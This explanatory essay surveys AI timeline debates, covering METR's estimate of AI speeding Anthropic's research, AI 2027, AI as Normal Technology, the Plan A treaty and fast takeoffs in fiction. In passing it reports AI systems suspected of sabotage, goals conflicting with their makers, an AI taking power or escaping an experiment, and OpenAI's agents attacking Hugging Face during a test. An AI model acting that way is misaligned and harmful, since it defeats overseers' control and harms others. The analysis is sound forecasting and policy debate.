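On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on a set of tests (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed.

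Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used these figures to revise their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would be speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In the story, AI has this much effect about five months later. In August, the chance of this much acceleration by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive version. The forecasters now gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

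AI could be less capable than the story predicted by this point, yet be speeding up research more. That would reconcile the five-month lead with the group's August grades, which rated progress as slower, though the two estimates are also based on different data.

Much of the new forecast depends on METR's guess of 80%, which outsiders cannot check. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number from the public report, including most of the evidence METR found convincing.

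In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) had largely accepted METR's findings before he reconsidered what they implied. He argues that they are evidence only about automating AI research. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from hospitals, courts or factories before it could outdo experts there, and this is where people with long timelines usually expect progress to slow. He also suspects that Anthropic's faster progress is due in large part to extra computing power for experiments, whereas METR had ruled out only faster growth in the computing power used for training.

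Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI at work. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than in *AI 2027*. Naam thinks tests favour tidy tasks with clear answers over the messy tasks of real work. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures, and METR studied only Anthropic. Both could be right if AI is improving very fast on tidy tasks and more slowly on messy ones. In that case, the disagreement is about which kind of task limits AI research.

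Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, took a position between them. He put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 a little below 50%, and worried that some people now treated superintelligence that year as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility.

The forecasters wanted a slowdown in AI development before their forecasts moved much earlier, though the earlier dates seem to have made them want it sooner. In 2025 they made no policy recommendations. By August 2026 they had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, even though Kokotajlo's predicted dates were then, if anything, later than when *AI 2027* came out. In November, with much earlier dates, they called a pause or a slower pace "incredibly urgent".

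### Who read it

About a million people visited the story's web page in its first few weeks, and video versions drew millions of views, according to the podcast 80,000 Hours. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, recommended the story. Vice President JD Vance read it, Axios' *First look* reports. In a May 2025 interview, he seemed to refer to it while discussing the AI arms race between the United States and China, according to Antena 3.

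The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AI 2027 did real damage in Washington. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote in November 2025 that many of its talking points had resonated there, and that the country had built its AI policy around the fantasy that AGI was near. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having believed it.

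It is well documented that officials knew the story, but Marcus offers little evidence that it changed what they did. AI 2027 presented the race with China as a cause of disaster, yet the Trump administration later rejected a slowdown because of China. If the story influenced the White House at all, it may have convinced officials more that AI was powerful than that racing was dangerous.

Visitor numbers also don't measure how many readers changed their minds about when AGI will arrive. People who choose to read a long story about an AI takeover probably already expect AGI soon.

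### Why detail persuades

The probabilities below are invented for a reader who finds every step of the story likely. Each one applies only if all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance, given the steps before it | Chance that the story has come true so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all of a company's coding by 2027 | 80% | 80% |
| It automates the rest of AI research within months | 80% | 64% |
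| Superintelligence follows soon afterwards | 80% | 51% |
| Its goals conflict with those of its makers | 80% | 41% |
| The company and the government carry on anyway | 80% | 33% |

This reader agrees with the authors at every point and should still bet two to one against the whole story.

People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a single claim it contains, although it can't be. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper. In one of their studies, they asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked a second group of forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although the countries could also have broken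 off relations for other reasons. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine.

Causes also make the story in *AI 2027* more convincing. China has stolen Agent-2 and is close behind, so a company keeps running an AI that it suspects of sabotage. The theft makes the company's decision easier to believe, but it is also one more event that has to happen for the forecast to come true.

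AI 2027 defends its detail by arguing that claims about the future are often so vague that nobody can tell afterwards who was right. It adds that working out a whole sequence of events revealed questions that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The grading exercise supports the first point, because nobody could calculate a figure like 65% of the predicted pace for a claim as vague as "AI will transform society".

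The story's ending can also be more likely than the story as a whole. Lifland thought there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI would develop the particular goals in the story, but many other goals could lead it to take power. The 33% in the table is the chance of disaster by one route, so a reader estimating the total risk would have to add the chances of disaster by other routes.

### What calling it science fiction leaves out

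Marcus called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science". In January 2026, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* opened by comparing human extinction to a science fiction trope, but added that experts now debate the danger seriously. Qubit thought fears of AI came mainly from science fiction and the *Terminator* films.

AI 2027 anticipates this objection. In the story, most politicians and journalists in May 2027 still underestimate AI, partly because superintelligence "sounds like science fiction". Sceptical readers may recognise themselves in that passage, but it doesn't answer their objection.

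Marcus also argued that the future was far more likely to differ from the story than to match it, but that is true of every detailed scenario. He compared the story to marketing for AI companies that want investors to believe AGI is close. That may be so, but a correct forecast would help those companies raise money just as well. His only important complaint was that the reasoning behind the forecast was thin. The date depends on the 15% assumption, which supports that complaint.

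His argument was weaker when he treated Kokotajlo's move to later dates as proof that AGI would not come in 2027. If Kokotajlo's changes of mind are good evidence when he moves his dates later, they must also count when he moves them earlier, as he did a year afterward.

Some readers have called *AI 2027* science fiction without meaning to dismiss it, and ask what its plot needs in order to work. Its main characters are countries, companies and AI systems, and the race ending resembles old tales about a king betrayed by a trusted adviser. The slowdown ending works only if someone can build a safe superintelligence that solves everyone's problems, much like a genie. Lifland acknowledged the same weakness when he said the good ending relied on luck.

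Calling AI 2027 science fiction is a fair warning to anyone who takes the leaked memo or the biological weapon for a prediction, or who believes the story because it is exciting. But the label is not evidence about how fast the length of tasks AI can complete will double, or about whether an AI that excels at AI research will soon be able to do everything else. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management expert quoted by Antena 3, objected that AI would need many more practical skills for such a story to come true, and that the enormous inertia of the real world would delay any complete change in society. These objections are to the forecast itself, and would apply equally if AI 2027 were only a table of dates.

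## Slow arrival as an argument and as a story

Two weeks after *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work, even when the technology is good. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its own scenario of slow arrival, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040, but only because the United States and China agree to delay it. The group wants this deal because it expects AI to advance very fast without it. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor expects slow change anyway, and so has little reason to want the deal.

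### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their framework from an older theory of how innovations spread. They call new methods inventions, and they call the products that companies build with those methods innovations. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows, and it may require companies to reorganise or legislators to change the law. The examples in this table come from Narayanan's slides for a talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, at a World Bank conference.

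| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd into popular ideas and neglect others |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably enough |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn what the tool is good for |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and social norms have to change |

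Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, applies the stages to law. A better language model is an invention and a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, but diffusion requires law firms to adopt the tool widely. Narayanan adds that AI can pass the bar exam, but that a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions.

The strongest evidence for slow adoption comes from work in which mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two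 decades to develop because they have to learn on real roads, and companies can't let them drive there much until they are fairly safe.

Narayanan also cites radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better than them within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan says this does not seem to be because radiologists are still better than AI at any particular skill, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If he is right, AI could pass every test of a radiologist's abilities years before hospitals needed fewer radiologists.

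In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor corrected some of their supporters in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Interest in the essay had surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. They wrote that this made no sense, because they had never predicted that AI would stop improving. They expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities grow quickly, so they don't think a weak model supports their view or a breakthrough refutes it. The best evidence for or against their view is therefore how much people use AI and what they get from it.

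### A dispute about the present

The two sides disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The AI Futures Project's reply to their essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Differences in the questions may account for much of the gap. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan for oversights is using it for a clinical decision, but might not call that a second opinion on a diagnosis.

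They also interpret the same figures differently. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The second range is a quarter of the first, so the calculation must assume that AI makes people about 25% more productive while they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that many people use AI, but only lightly. The AI Futures Project replies that time spent is a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

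One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples supports their argument less than they suggest. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. GPT-5 then began choosing the model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. Habit had held people back, as the theory predicts, but one product change removed much of that obstacle almost at once.

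All these figures are more than a year old, and none measures how long organisations will take to rebuild themselves around AI, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor are predicting.

### Who has to adopt AI for it to matter

The AI Futures Project's most important objection is that slow adoption by hospitals may not matter. In its forecasts, the organisations that need to adopt AI early are AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies face few rules about using their own models and are very good at using them. If AI speeds up AI research inside those companies, it could reach superintelligence while hospitals are still testing Epic's sepsis alarms.

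Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. Even a cleverer model can't get the results of a drug trial before the trial is done. They also thought in 2025 that researchers were nowhere near building AI that could improve itself without people. In a footnote, however, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI achieves such self-improvement. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress. People still directed the work, so this doesn't prove that AI can improve itself without them, but it is the kind of evidence that should worry Narayanan and Kapoor.

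The attack on Hugging Face is a more direct problem for their theory. They argue that the benefits and risks of AI appear when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so society has many chances to step in. But OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, before any customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that connecting agents to computers from which they can reach the internet already counts as deployment. In that case, a company can deploy dangerous AI without anyone outside the company making a decision, and slow adoption elsewhere gives little protection.

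None of this shows that the wider economy will change quickly. The AI Futures Project is more convincing about what could happen inside a few companies, while Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about offices, courts and hospitals.

### A middle future that isn't slow

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can find a consistent position between their essay and *AI 2027*. Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) had already tried in *A Medium Scenario*, written in response to the *AI 2027* team's call for alternative scenarios. It uses "low" for futures in which new AI has little effect, "high" for those in which superintelligence brings utopia or extinction, and "medium" for those with large effects but no superintelligence.

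In their story, AI becomes reliable and able to handle long tasks by spring 2027, but its raw intelligence stalls just below that of the cleverest 4% of people. That is enough for most office jobs, and by summer employers have almost stopped hiring for them. Managers avoid mass dismissals because they fear bad publicity, and lawyers protect themselves with rules about who may practise. Unemployed young people spend their days with AI friends on a social network that makes videos tailored to each user. Humans still do most AI research, which needs exceptional people.

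The story is consistent, and unlike *AI 2027*, it separates AI that can do most jobs from AI that can rapidly improve itself. But "medium" describes how far AI gets, not how fast. A reader looking for a calm alternative would find most office work changing within about two years.

Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues expected to be wrong about many details and probably some larger matters. They were far more confident about the category, calling at least a medium future within five to ten years "nearly certain". They did no calculation to reach that confidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on adoption is a good reason to doubt it. The story also opens with a warning against extending trends. When the last two astronauts left the Moon in December 1972, people had gone from their first spaceflights to walking there in little more than a decade, and it would have seemed obvious that they would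 soon go further.

### Resilience or a treaty

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can predict how AI will change society, so they want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to cope with surprises. They recommend protecting the free press and fair labour markets, which would help in many kinds of crisis. They also want governments to speed up useful adoption of AI by training workers, digitising records and building energy infrastructure.

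*AI as Normal Technology* rejects nonproliferation, which means restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organizations. It argues that if only a handful of companies have powerful AI, one failure affects everyone, and society gets no practice at dealing with smaller failures. It also warns that drastic measures designed to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, whose main dangers would be familiar ones such as inequality.

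The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading a technology widely makes it easier to handle in an emergency. It points out that a government trying to stop terrorists from moving money would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Still, it describes Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75% allies, since both sides want AI companies to be more open, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and people can support those policies without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

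A treaty to delay superintelligence does depend on that question. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments would be taking control of the world's AI chips to prevent something that wasn't going to happen.

### The steps in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such a treaty year by year. The table adds details from *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and from 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

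| Date in the story | Event |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to stop racing towards superintelligence. |
| 2030 | Superintelligence would have arrived this year without the deal. |
| Early 2030s | Companies train better AI under a limit that both countries raise together. |
| 2032–33 | Economic growth reaches about 85% a year. |
| 2033 | Americans start to receive a citizen's dividend of $25,000 each per year. |
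| 2035 | The dividend reaches $1.6 million, after adjusting for falling prices. |
| Mid-2030s | Both countries pause AI at the level of the best human experts. |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans still have paid work. |
| 2040 | Governments give trusted AI the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows. |

The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to licensed data centres and trace old ones through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Each country could also destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed. One proposal is to build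 these in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that attacking them would be less likely to start a world war.

During the pause, AI systems as good as the best human experts would work on making their successors safe. Alexander opposes a fifty-year pause because treaties fall apart, a hidden project would eventually succeed, and better chips and methods would one day let a university laboratory train a dangerous model.

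### A recommendation with predictions inside it

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The project does not expect governments to adopt the plan, but it predicts what would happen if they did, so most of the table is a conditional forecast. If the United States and China never sign, nobody will be able to check whether the deal would have led to 85% growth.

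According to 80,000 Hours, the writers put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even under such a plan, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates give a 4–17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe. At the time of the July 2026 interview, his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, before the deal in the story is signed. A reader who took the title as the group's forecast for the arrival of superintelligence would be wrong by about a decade.

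Even the choice of 2040 partly serves the story. Alexander says superintelligence follows soon after the handover "just for narrative flow". He would let the trusted AI systems take until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure of their successors.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call their slow future "as much a prescription as a prediction", because they think people can choose to keep control of how AI is used. But they refuse to write dated scenarios. When the *AI 2027* team asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would be much like 2025, and they would not describe 2035 or 2045. In their view, such detail makes sense only to people who already believe that technology drives history. Without dated scenarios, their account avoids false precision but is harder to check.

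### Late but not gradual

Plan A falls in the late row of the grid of arrival dates and takeoff speeds, but its takeoff is far from gradual. In the AI Futures Project's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of roughly 70% a year. Governments in the story limit growth to one doubling a year because anything faster might upset the balance of power. In Alexander's example, America grows by 150% a year and China by 100%, so the ratio of America's economy to China's increases about ninefold in ten years.

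Specialists' terms make this sound slower than it is. Plan A has a moderate takeoff by Nick Bostrom's definition, since about five years separate AI at the level of the best experts from superintelligence. It probably has a slow takeoff by Paul Christiano's definition, which requires output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. Output would meet that test if it grew by 3% in each of the three years before the year of 85% growth.

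Kokotajlo accepts part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. He expects society to change more slowly than the speed of AI systems would suggest, because people will still think at their usual pace. In Plan A, this hardly slows the economy. Robots build factories in special zones away from people's homes, and AI advisers help voters and politicians agree on sensible policies. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect these steps to cause most of the delay, partly through planning disputes that could take a country a decade to settle but that an author can easily leave out.

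Alexander tells opponents of a slowdown that the world would grow faster under the slowdown he favors than in the future they expect. He says someone who hopes for a cure for cancer by 2050 would get it by 2035. The comparison works only if AI is as powerful as he believes. He admits that if AI would otherwise bring just a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything.

### What people called them

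Writers have attached dismissive labels to slow forecasts, fast forecasts and Plan A. The table includes two critics not mentioned above. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) attacks Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) are sceptical of people who expect AI to sweep away existing institutions.

| When | Who | Subject | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
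| 2025 | AI Futures Project | Evidence that adoption is slow | "a relic of the 2010s AI debate" |
| 2025 | Steve Newman, in *Lab vs. Life* | Slow timelines | They "ain't what they used to be" |
| 2026 | *AI is Not Normal Technology* | The popularity of the 2025 essay | "primarily because people would like it to be true" |
| May 2026 | Farrell and Shalizi | Sweeping predictions about AGI | "speculative non-fiction" |
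| July 2026 | Alexander | Plan A, which he supports | "weird sci-fi story" |
| July 2026 | Semafor | Plan A | "a bit like a fairy tale" |

The critics of slow timelines in this table call them outdated or comforting, not fictional. They are commenting on why people believe in slow timelines, and the same kind of comment applies equally to fast ones. An investor in AI companies might want a fast forecast to be true, and a frightened reader might want a slow one, but neither wish affects how soon hospitals will trust a new sepsis tool.

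Newman's remark is more informative, because the meaning of "slow" has changed. Narayanan and Kapoor have become the best-known defenders of slow change, yet they compare AI to electricity and expect most human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and controlling it. They say they could be considered sceptics only in Silicon Valley. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that such a future would be highly abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, writing that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title but wouldn't have made clear that they were offering an alternative to talk of superintelligence.

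Semafor's label is about politics. Its reporter thought Plan A required leaders to set aside greed and personal interest, and that brave leadership was scarcer than computer chips. This is a fair objection to a policy proposal, and the writers largely share it, given their own estimate of 5–20%. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to people who probably wouldn't listen.

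A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement identified a more specific weakness. In Plan A, the president makes a deal with China but leaves AI companies in private hands. The reader argued that a president would have no reason to make the deal without believing that superintelligence was coming and was this dangerous, and that a president who believed this would hardly leave it to private companies. It isn't impossible for a president to see the danger and still leave the companies private, since governments let private firms run nuclear power stations under close inspection. But nationalisation would be popular with voters who dislike AI companies, and the reader complained that the scenario never considers it.

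Other readers thought Plan A too timid. One wanted governments to stop researchers from publishing new ideas, because someone might discover a method so efficient that it needs no giant data centre. Plan A, by contrast, requires companies to publish their research. In that discussion, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its alternative "Plan S", a full shutdown, might be better than the plan it recommended.

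### Effects on the debate

The essay and *AI 2027* gave journalists a convenient pair of opposites. By September 2025, three *New York Times* opinion articles had discussed Narayanan and Kapoor's essay within a month. In one of them, Ezra Klein used the essay and *AI 2027* to represent two different views of AI, as Henry Farrell notes in *Understanding AI as a social technology*. In May 2026, the journalist Thompson still treated whether AI is "normal" as the fundamental question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

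There is much less evidence that the essay changed what anyone did. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who run AI strategy in various industries had begun to doubt their own caution because of the hype, and found support for that caution in the essay. These people had chosen to talk to the two writers, and nobody has compared their companies' decisions with those of other companies.

Each side also claims that the other's concerns get more attention. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that belief in superintelligence dominated public discussion, and asked for more research on ordinary harms. The AI Futures Project replied that papers on bias and fairness already outnumbered those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. Both could be right, because the first claim is about public discussion and the second is about conference papers.

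Plan A received press coverage, but any effect on governments is undocumented. Two months later Dario Amodei also called for an eventual agreement with authoritarian countries, but he was responding to recent events, so the similarity is not evidence that he got the idea from Plan A. Kokotajlo told Semafor that Plan A was meant as careful analysis, not persuasion, and hoped that more skilful people would turn it into something more compelling.

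These quotations also don't show that the labels changed anybody's timeline. Green and Brock's experiments on the label "fiction" can't settle that, because their readers saw the whole story, not just the label.

### Who has to prove what

Every predicted date for AGI is a conjecture. Calling only the early dates speculative makes the late ones look like a safe assumption that needs no defense, and calling only the late dates complacent does the same for the early ones.

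Narayanan and Kapoor define a speculative risk as one where we don't know whether the true risk is zero, but could find out through research. For example, early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no amount of measurement will reveal whether one will break out. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, like the asteroid.

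The AI Futures Project calls this distinction incoherent. Someone who knew the future would put the chance of both nuclear war and the asteroid strike at either 0% or 100%. Learning facts such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan could also change the estimate for nuclear war a great deal. The group adds that, by Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition, some risks they take seriously are speculative, such as AI eroding social trust.

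The distinction is less clear than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but it isn't useless. If research can settle a question before the danger arrives, governments should pay for the research before they do anything drastic. The essay recommends something close to this, since it makes reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. But the distinction doesn't justify ignoring a risk. Astronomers kept watching the asteroid YR4 because a 2% chance of impact was worth worrying about, and they had seven years to watch it. If superintelligence might arrive in two years, the research could finish too late.

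The AI Futures Project compares the argument to the first weeks of Covid. In early March 2020, some people extended the curve of infections and expected a pandemic. Others thought the world rarely changes so fast and that the alarm rested on too many unproven assumptions. The people who expected a pandemic were right, but we can't tell from one case how often such alarms are right, and the group itself mentions the needless panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It argues more convincingly that people shouldn't act as if they were safe just because a danger is uncertain.

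Forecasts of fast and slow arrival each have a trend in their favour. The length of tasks AI can complete has grown quickly for years, while factories took decades to reorganise around electric power. Someone who expects a well-tested trend to break should explain why. But the first trend concerns what AI can do, and the second concerns how long people take to adopt a technology, so neither shows that the opposing forecast is the speculative one.

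A forecaster with a good record also deserves some trust, but only on the subject of that record. Narayanan and Kapoor call Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology "eerily accurate", but he has conceded that his predictions about its effects on society mostly got the direction of change wrong. Readers therefore have more reason to trust him on what AI will be able to do next year than on his forecast that 8% of Americans will have jobs in 2036. Narayanan and Kapoor have less of a record to judge, because they give few dates and no probabilities. They did predict that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Researchers can test those claims without waiting decades.

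Coercion is another reason to require a stronger case from one side. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On that view, someone who wants to ban a training run needs a stronger justification than someone who wants to fund safety research. But this is a standard for justifying policies, and it doesn't make a late date for AGI more likely than an early one.

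How heavy the burden should be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a restriction would prevent 20 units of harm if superintelligence is near, and do one unit of harm if it isn't. Governments should then adopt the restriction if they think superintelligence has more than about a 5% chance of being near. If the restriction would instead do ten units of harm, the chance has to be above 33%. These numbers are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can estimate the real ones, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. But a government that does nothing because it has no reliable estimate is still acting as if the chance is low.

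## Why stories about AI move fast

In the film *Terminator 2* (1991), the American military switches on a computer system called Skynet on 4 August 1997. Skynet becomes self-aware on 29 August and starts a nuclear war the same day. Many stories about AI show change this sudden, and people who dismiss fast forecasts as science fiction may have such plots in mind. But writers have reasons to make change sudden that have nothing to do with how AI works.

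### How long the change takes in seven stories

The times in this table are rough, because some of these writers give dates and others leave readers to work them out from the plot.

| Work | What happens | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (film, 1970) | A computer in charge of American nuclear weapons joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and blackmails both governments | Apparently days |
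| *Terminator 2* (film, 1991) | Skynet goes from being switched on to starting a nuclear war | 25 days |
| Vernor Vinge, *A Fire Upon the Deep* (novel, 1992) | Researchers revive an ancient AI by accident, and it becomes superintelligent and turns on them | Days |
| Gwern Branwen, "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (short story, 2022) | An AI escapes from a machine learning experiment and takes over the world | Apparently days |
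| Isaac Asimov, *I, Robot* (linked stories, 1950) | Robots progress from looking after a child to running the world economy | More than 50 years |
| Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (novella, 2010) | People raise digital creatures while the companies behind them fail | More than 10 years, with no takeover |
| Charles Stross, *Accelerando* (novel, 2005) | Computers spread from people's jackets to swarms around the Sun | Three or four decades |

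In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of an older essay with additions from 2003, the computer scientist and novelist Vinge (2013) calls a takeoff hard if superhuman machines gain control within a few hundred hours, and soft if the change takes decades, perhaps more than a century. He thinks people could plan for a soft takeoff much more easily. Skynet's 25 days come to 600 hours, so *Terminator 2* is close to a hard takeoff. Asimov and Stross describe soft takeoffs. None of the seven stories falls between the two, where the scenario AI 2027 would go.

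The speed of change in these stories has little to do with when AI arrives. Asimov's first robots go on sale in the 1990s, about when the military switches on Skynet, but take half a century to transform society. Vinge's ancient AI wakes up in the far future and takes only days to do so.

*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) also shows how fast a "slow" story can feel. Its three parts are called "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity", and roughly a decade passes between chapters. The passages collected in *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a post on the forum LessWrong, give figures for the growth of computing. Early in the book there are ten microprocessors for every person, and their number doubles every 14 months. By the fourth decade of the century, processors have ten thousand times the thinking power of all human brains combined, and their number doubles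 every 20 million seconds, or about seven and a half months.

A ten-thousandfold lead takes a little over 13 doublings. At the faster rate, the machines in Stross's soft takeoff would go from equalling humanity to having that lead in between eight and nine years. They would be running the world within a decade.

### What researchers have counted

These seven works make a useful contrast, but they can't show that most stories about AI move fast. That would require measuring how long the change takes in a large sample of stories.

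Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, came closest. With the help of six critics and a novelist from Japan's association of science fiction writers, they selected 115 fictional AIs from works published between 1912 and 2019. They recorded 20 facts about each one, including whether it was conscious, whether it could learn, how human it looked and what work it did. A statistical method that groups similar cases together then sorted the AIs into four types:

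- 46 were humanlike characters, such as Astro Boy.
- 26 were "buddies" that help people do a job, such as HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.
- 25 were infrastructure, such as Skynet. All of these came from 1970 or later.
- 18 were simple, inflexible machines.

The 20 facts that Osawa and colleagues recorded include whether an AI could learn, but not how long it took to change the society around it. No other published study appears to have measured this, so the claim that stories about AI usually move fast is based on well-known examples.

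Familiar examples can be misleading. Osawa and colleagues also rated how friendly each AI was to humans on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average across all 115 works is about 0.73. Anyone who generalised from Skynet would have guessed a much lower number. Familiar examples could also be misleading about speed, if people remember the fast stories and forget the slow ones.

Adding speed to the existing data would not show how fast AI develops in the stories most people see. Osawa and colleagues wanted variety, so they left out imitations, and an AI like Skynet would count once however many screenwriters copied it. Their sample also contains 93 novels and only seven films, although films probably reach far more people. Researchers would need to sample works by how many people watched or read them. Two people could then independently estimate the time between the first AI with human abilities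 and a transformed society. Osawa and colleagues' two raters agreed closely on the other facts, so this should be possible wherever the plot gives enough clues.

### A wall across the future

Vinge thought that superhuman AI posed a special problem for novelists. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected rapid change because, as the mathematician I. J. Good had argued in the 1960s, a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a cleverer successor, which could build an even cleverer one. Vinge concluded that the change would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards.

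Vinge called this change the Singularity, a point beyond which our present ideas about the world no longer apply. He suggested that science fiction writers may have been the first to feel its effects, because some of them try to work out in detail what technology will do. They could once place superhuman beings millions of years in the future, but now their most careful reasoning led to something unknowable that would happen soon. Vinge described this as "an opaque wall across the future". In a later interview with the magazine Reason, he compared trying to understand events beyond the Singularity to a flatworm trying to understand opera.

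The difficulty is practical as well as philosophical. A novelist can tell readers that a character is a thousand times cleverer than any human, but then has to invent the character's plans and conversation with an ordinary brain. Writers can avoid the problem in several ways:

- They can end the story at the change, or have the heroes prevent it, as in *Terminator 2*.
- They can leap over it. In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, as The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) describes, the characters are shut away in something like time capsules and wake to find that humanity has left for some unknown realm. Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine, uses the label "post-Singularity fiction" for another novel set after the change, Stross's *Singularity Sky*.
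- They can keep superintelligence at a distance. Vinge wrote that authors of space adventures had a "bag of tricks" for this. His own trick in *A Fire Upon the Deep* is to change the laws of physics, so that superintelligence can exist only in the outer regions of the galaxy and people elsewhere can still have adventures.

A story that skips over a change makes it look sudden even if it wasn't. Vinge's sleepers sleep through the change, so it would feel the same to them whether it took a weekend or eighty years. A reader who remembers such a book as a story about sudden change may be remembering a gap in the narration.

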